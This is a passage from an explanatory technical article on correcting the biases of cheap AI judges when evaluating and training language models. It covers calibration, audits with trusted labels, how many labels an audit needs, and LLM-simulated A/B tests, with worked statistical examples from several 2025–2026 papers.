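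Zhu and colleagues turn this into two stages of training. The policy first learns from the cheap labels. The developer then freezes the policy and uses the expert labels to train a small adapter inside it, which converts the student's answers into the expert's. Halving the permitted error multiplies the number of expert labels in their guarantee by at least 2^(D+2), which is 128 for D = 5 and about 4 million for D = 20. Without the cheap labels, a much larger dimension replaces D.

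An AI judge that consistently prefers longer answers might meet the conditions, because an adapter could learn to reverse that preference. A judge that misses a distinction would not meet them. For example, if its labels lead the policy to treat a morning headache and an evening one alike, the adapter receives the same input for both and can't give them different answers. Zhu and colleagues doubt that, for medical advice, crowdworkers without medical training would meet the conditions.

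Zhu and colleagues construct a toy case that meets the conditions by dividing the true policy's log-probabilities by 5 and rescaling to get the proxy policy. The proxy is less decisive but ranks the responses in the same order. Real AI judges are harder to assess, because checking the conditions requires knowing the policy that the expert labels are meant to teach. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so AI labels may help even when some conditions fail.

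Some expert labels are always necessary, however close the match, because training on cheap labels alone can learn only the student's policy, no matter how many there are.

### New responses and mistaken people

The weights in DDPO compare the two models that wrote the training responses, and neither is the policy in training. The corrected loss is therefore right for the kind of pairs that the AI judge labelled, but the trained policy may produce very different responses. Suppose the AI judge badly overrates a kind of response that makes up one in 1,000 of those in the dataset. The 500 human-labelled pairs contain 1,000 responses, so there is about a 37% chance that none is of this kind and the correction does nothing about the error. If one does appear, its label may be multiplied by 100. The correction is right on average over the possible samples of 500 pairs, but it can be wrong for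 the one sample the developer has.

Labelling fresh responses from the current policy reduces this problem. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) prove in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* that, in a simplified setting with large enough batches, each update makes the next batch of responses more informative about the best policy. The GRPO version of ABC-Align also uses fresh responses, but it needs trusted scores at every update. A program can supply those scores for mathematics. For tasks that a program can't score, people would have to keep judging responses throughout training.

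All these methods also assume the human labels are correct. Zhu and colleagues note that human raters tend to prefer longer answers even when those answers are less informative. Suppose careful judges and the AI judge both prefer the long answer 40% of the time, but the hurried people who supply the 500 labels prefer it 55% of the time. The correction would then add 15 points of length bias to AI labels that had none.

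## Auditing an AI judge on Chatbot Arena prompts

A developer with several candidate policies can have an AI judge score their responses and choose the policy with the highest average. But the judge's errors may favour one policy over another. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) applies the surrogate index to this problem. The method uses a small set of trusted labels to convert judge scores into expected labels, then labels a few responses from each new policy to check that the conversion still works.

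### Calibrating the judge

The procedure has four steps:

1. Generate responses from every policy to the same prompts, and have a cheap judge score them all.
2. Collect trusted labels for a small random sample of responses from one policy, the base policy.
3. Fit a map from judge score to expected label, and average the mapped scores for each policy.
4. For each new policy, collect trusted labels on a sample of its responses and test whether the map is right on average. If it isn't, refit the map with labels from that policy or decline to report an absolute score for it.

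The map comes from isotonic regression, which finds the non-decreasing function of the score that best fits the labels. Where a higher score has a lower label, it uses the average of the neighbouring labels.

| Judge score | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted label | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Fitted value | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The labels and the fitted values both average 0.54. Averaging neighbours never changes the total, so the two means always match on the data used for the fit.

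A judge that is biased toward long answers may give a good short answer and a mediocre long one the same score, and no map from the score alone can separate them. The recommended version therefore predicts the label from both score and length, ranks the responses by that prediction, and fits the isotonic map to the ranks.

### The identity behind the audit

The calibrated score is a learned reward, r̂, and the trusted label plays the part of the true reward, r. For any policy π,

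E_π[r] − E_π[r̂] = E_π[r − r̂].

The left side is the policy's true average minus its calibrated average. The right side is the mean residual, where a residual is the trusted label minus the calibrated score (the reward error with its sign reversed). The two sides are equal because the difference between two averages is the average of the differences. The mean residual in a sample from a policy therefore directly estimates how far off its calibrated average is. Landesberg and Narayan call a mean residual of zero "mean transport" and check it with a t-test.

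Mean transport is a weaker condition than Prentice's, which concerns the whole distribution of labels at each score and length. If Prentice's condition holds and the map is accurate, the mean residual is zero, but it can also be zero because errors cancel. Suppose the map underrates short answers by 0.1 and overrates long ones by 0.1, and a new policy writes equal numbers of both. The errors average to zero, so the policy passes an audit of any size even though the map is wrong about every response.

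Landesberg and Narayan suggest a stronger check that tests the residuals separately in each tenth of the score range. This check would still miss the errors in this example if short and long answers receive similar scores, because the errors would also cancel within each tenth. The developer would have to compare residuals by length to find them.

### Five policies and 4,961 prompts

The main benchmark used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena and five policies. The base policy was Llama 3.3 70B with a plain system prompt. The second policy was the same model with a different random seed, and the third had a system prompt about choosing among parallel universes. The fourth was the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and the fifth was instructed to confuse and mislead the user.

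The judge was GPT-4.1 nano, and the trusted labels came from GPT-5, not from people. Both models used the same grading prompt, so the benchmark measures how well calibration predicts one OpenAI model's scores from another's. If both models overrate flattery, for example, the audit would not detect the error.

The table averages over samples of 500 to 5,000 prompts and labelled shares of 5% to 100%. The interval figures exclude the unhelpful policy.

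| Score | Pairs of policies ranked correctly | 95% intervals that contain the true average |
|---|---|---|
| Uncalibrated | 90.9% | 0% |
| Calibrated on judge score | 91.8% | about 95% |
| Calibrated on judge score and length | 94.4% | about 95% |

With the full set of prompts and 5% of the labels, calibration on score and length ranked 99% of pairs correctly.

Calibration improves ranking only modestly on average, and the percentages overstate how accurate the methods are because the unhelpful policy was so bad that it was easy to rank. Five policies make ten pairs, four of which include that policy. If every method ranked it last, accuracy on the other six pairs was about 85% without calibration and 91% with it.

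Auditing also reduces the savings. Labelling every response with GPT-5 would have cost $55, while the judge plus 5% of the labels cost $4.05, a saving of about 14-fold. Auditing four new policies with 200 labels each, at the same price per label, would add $1.76 and reduce the saving to about 9-fold.

### Why ordinary confidence intervals failed

An ordinary confidence interval around the average judge score reflects only how much the average would change with a different sample of prompts. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, 5,000 responses give an interval of about ±0.006, but the uncalibrated averages were typically off by 0.08. Scoring more responses would narrow the interval without correcting this error.

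Calibrated averages are also uncertain because a different sample of trusted labels would have produced a different map. With 1,000 prompts and 50 labels, this source of uncertainty accounted for about 90% of the variance. Intervals that treated the map as exact contained the true average only 15% to 52% of the time. Landesberg and Narayan instead resampled the prompts 2,000 times and refitted the map each time. They also added the mean residual of the labelled responses to each estimate, as in prediction-powered inference. The new intervals contained the true average 93% to 99% of the time.

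The same calculation shows how to divide a budget. If the judge costs c_S per score and a trusted label costs c_Y, the best share of responses to label is

√((c_S/c_Y) · (σ_cal²/σ_eval²)),

where σ_cal² is the variance that a single label contributes through the map and σ_eval² is the variance that a single scored response contributes. In the benchmark this was √(0.064 × 0.45), or 17%, so labelling only 5% was cheap but not the most precise use of the money.

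Landesberg and Narayan also tried to evaluate new policies without generating responses from them, by reweighting the base policy's existing responses. Even with stabilised weights, this method ranked only 47% of pairs correctly, slightly worse than guessing. Only 19% of the base policy's responses fell in the region that holds 90% of the larger Llama model's responses. The probabilities used for the weights were also unreliable, since they differed substantially even between the base policy and its copy.

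### The policy that failed

Landesberg and Narayan tested four new policies, so they divided the usual 5% significance level by four. Three policies passed. The unhelpful one failed because the calibrated score overrated it by an average of 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1 (a mean residual of −0.31). They declined to report an absolute score for it.

They add that the unhelpful policy's rank is still right, because its corrected value of about 0.48 is well below the other policies' values of about 0.75. But by the identity, a corrected value of 0.48 implies an uncorrected value of 0.79, which would put the unhelpful policy first. The ranking accuracy is too high for that, so 0.48 is probably the uncorrected value.

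A bias of 0.31 is also easy to find. If residuals have a standard deviation of 0.25, about ten labels would usually be enough.

A second experiment used programming problems, with unit tests as the trusted labels and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Two variants of the base policy passed the audit. GPT-4o-mini's own code failed the audit with a mean residual of −0.065, and deliberately buggy code failed with −0.280. Landesberg and Narayan attribute the first failure to the model judging its own work.

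There is a simpler explanation. The base policy's code passed 87.4% of the tests and GPT-4o-mini's passed 80.9%, a difference of exactly 6.5 points, so the calibrated score showed no difference between them. Passing an audit does not show that a judge can tell good responses from bad ones. The two variants that passed had almost the same success rate as the base policy, so a judge that gave every program the same score would have produced nearly the same audit results.

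### How many labels an audit needs

To detect a bias of size δ with 80% power at the 5% level, an audit needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · σ²/δ²

labels, where σ is the standard deviation of the residuals. With σ = 0.25 and δ = 0.05, this is 7.84 × 25 = 196. The last column divides the significance level among four policies.

| Bias to detect | Labels, one policy | Labels per policy, four policies |
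|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 49 | 70 |
| 0.05 | 196 | 279 |
| 0.02 | 1,226 | 1,742 |

Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 labels per policy but plan their benchmark around detecting differences of 0.02 between policies. An audit of the recommended size would usually miss a bias of 0.02. With 50 labels, even a policy with a bias of 0.05 would pass about 70% of the time.

A developer who wants evidence that the bias is small should require the whole 95% confidence interval for the mean residual to lie between −0.05 and 0.05. If the true bias is zero, about 263 labels give an 80% chance of meeting that requirement. Checking each tenth of the score range for a bias of 0.05 would take about 1,960 labels.

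A developer with enough trusted labels for an audit of this size could also simply average them, without using the judge. If judge scores and labels have a correlation of 0.5, adding unlimited judge scores to 196 labels gives about the same precision as 261 labels alone. The much narrower intervals in the benchmark depend on treating the judge's bias as zero once a policy has passed the audit.

### When quality changes but the judge does not

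Calibration can fail even if the judge scores every policy's responses in the same way. In the earlier example of classical error, the calibrated score was half the judge's score. If a new policy's responses are all better by 1, their judge scores rise by 1 but their calibrated scores rise by only 0.5, so the mean residual is 0.5. This happens because the calibration map gives the average quality of the base policy's responses at each judge score, and the new policy's responses with the same score are better on average.

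Landesberg and Narayan found this weakness in a test on 9,999 preference pairs. They varied the share of positive labels in the calibration data from 30% to 70%, while the share in the test data stayed near 51%. The bias of the calibrated estimate ranged from −0.14 to +0.14. An older correction, devised for medical screening, remained almost unbiased:

true pass rate = (judge's pass rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1).

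Sensitivity is the share of good responses the judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad ones it fails. When the shares matched, the calibrated estimate was more accurate, with a typical error of 0.009 compared with 0.032.

The screening correction needs both error rates to be the same for every policy, which is also doubtful. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, cite an analysis of three AI judges assessing web agents. The judges recognised 84% to 88% of successes among the shortest third of attempts, but only 18% to 48% among the longest third. In a partly simulated comparison of four agents, correcting all of them with the same error rates never produced the right ranking in 250 repetitions. Auditing a random sample of each agent's attempts kept the largest bias below 0.003.

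Small differences in the judge's error rates can matter when policies are close. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) gives an example in which a new version succeeds on 65% of tasks, 2 points more than the old one. If the judge's sensitivity is 3 points lower for the new version, it misses a further 0.03 × 65 = 1.95 points of successes, and the measured change becomes a loss of 0.25 points. Testing on more tasks would not remove this bias, but human labels for both versions' outputs could reveal it.

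### Replacing people in A/B tests

Companies have also considered using a language model to simulate users rather than to act as a judge. In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, Spotify researchers Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026) work out when an A/B test on user behaviour predicted by a model would give the same answer as a test on people.

Let W be the version shown, X the user's characteristics, Y the person's behaviour and Y* the model's prediction of it. P is 0 for data from a human experiment and 1 for data from an experiment on the model alone. The framework adapts two assumptions of the surrogate index:

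- Surrogacy: given X and Y*, Y is independent of W.
- Comparability: given X and Y*, Y is independent of P, and the human data cover the predictions that occur in the new experiment.

If μ(x, y*) is the average human outcome for each combination of characteristics and prediction, then

effect on people = E[μ(X, Y*) | P = 1, W = 1] − E[μ(X, Y*) | P = 1, W = 0].

It's fine if the model's predictions are too high or too low, because μ corrects for that. But they have to reflect everything about the new version that affects people's behaviour.

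A language model can also give different predictions for the same user, and this noise shrinks the estimated effect by the reliability ratio. More users do not correct the shrinkage, so Persson and colleagues recommend averaging several predictions per user. In a simulation with heavy noise and a true effect of 0.30, the calibrated estimate was 0.02 with one prediction per user and 0.28 with 200.

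Persson and colleagues tested the framework on archived experiments from the news site Upworthy, using 417 pairs of headlines in which only one was a question. Phrasing the headline as a question lowered readers' click rate by 0.116 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini's predictions, averaged over ten draws, gave a reduction of 0.045 points, or 39% of the human effect. Two flexible calibration methods raised the estimated reduction to 0.079 and 0.072 points. They describe the gap as closed because the remaining difference was not statistically significant, but these estimates are 68% and 62% of the human effect.

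Their main warning is that such a test depends on assumptions that an experiment randomising people does not need. Past experiments can reveal violations of surrogacy, but they cannot confirm that it holds for a new kind of treatment. The assumptions are therefore least credible for unfamiliar interventions, where avoiding a human experiment would be most useful. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* describes the Upworthy data as a near-ideal case and warns that a calibration may stop working when the provider updates the language model.

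### From evaluation to training

Evaluation needs accurate averages, but training depends on differences between responses to the same prompt. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested a judge on 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts with four responses each. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels overall, but only 0.27 within prompts. Choosing the response the judge scored highest achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have brought.

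Part of the problem was that the judge gave equal scores in 67% of comparisons. In a separate test with two responses per prompt, asking the judge to compare them directly raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21% to 61%. Isotonic calibration on the score alone would not have helped, because it never reverses the order of two scores and can create more ties.

Training can also stop errors from cancelling. Suppose short and long answers are equally good in the example where the map underrates short ones by 0.1 and overrates long ones by 0.1. The starting policy writes equal numbers of both, so the errors cancel and it passes the audit. Training at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of a long answer by exp(0.2/0.1), or 7.4, which raises long answers to 88% of the total and moves the mean residual to −0.076. Although the judge and the map haven't changed, the trained policy would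 probably fail an audit of 196 labels.

Training may also push scores above the highest in the calibration data, where an isotonic map is flat and unsupported by labels. Landesberg and Narayan advise against reporting absolute scores when more than 5% of a policy's responses score outside the labelled range and the map is flat at its ends.

A policy trained against the calibrated score therefore needs an audit at each checkpoint, with labels on that checkpoint's own responses. Auditing every 50 updates in a run of 1,000 means 20 audits, or 3,920 labels at 196 each. Even if the map were right throughout, 20 independent tests at the 5% level would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Dividing the significance level by 20 lowers that chance to about 5% but raises the total to about 7,500 labels.

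Once the developer uses those labels to choose a checkpoint, they are no longer independent of the choice. With 196 labels and σ = 0.25, each estimated mean residual has a standard error of about 0.018. If 20 checkpoints are equally good and the developer picks the one with the highest corrected score, that score will be too high by about 0.033 on average. Labelling a new sample of responses from the chosen checkpoint gives an unbiased estimate.

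Refitting the map to the audit labels and then testing it on the same labels is worse, because isotonic regression preserves the mean of the data it is fitted to. The mean residual would be exactly zero, however badly the map fits the policy's other responses.

Even within one audit, ordinary confidence intervals become unreliable if they are checked repeatedly as labels arrive. In simulations by Ameur and colleagues, 95% intervals recalculated after every attempt contained the true success rate at every check in only 53.5% of runs. A confidence sequence, a wider kind of interval designed for continuous checking, contained it at every check in 99.5% of runs. This guarantee holds only if the agent does not change during the audit, so a developer has to start a new sequence after each training update.
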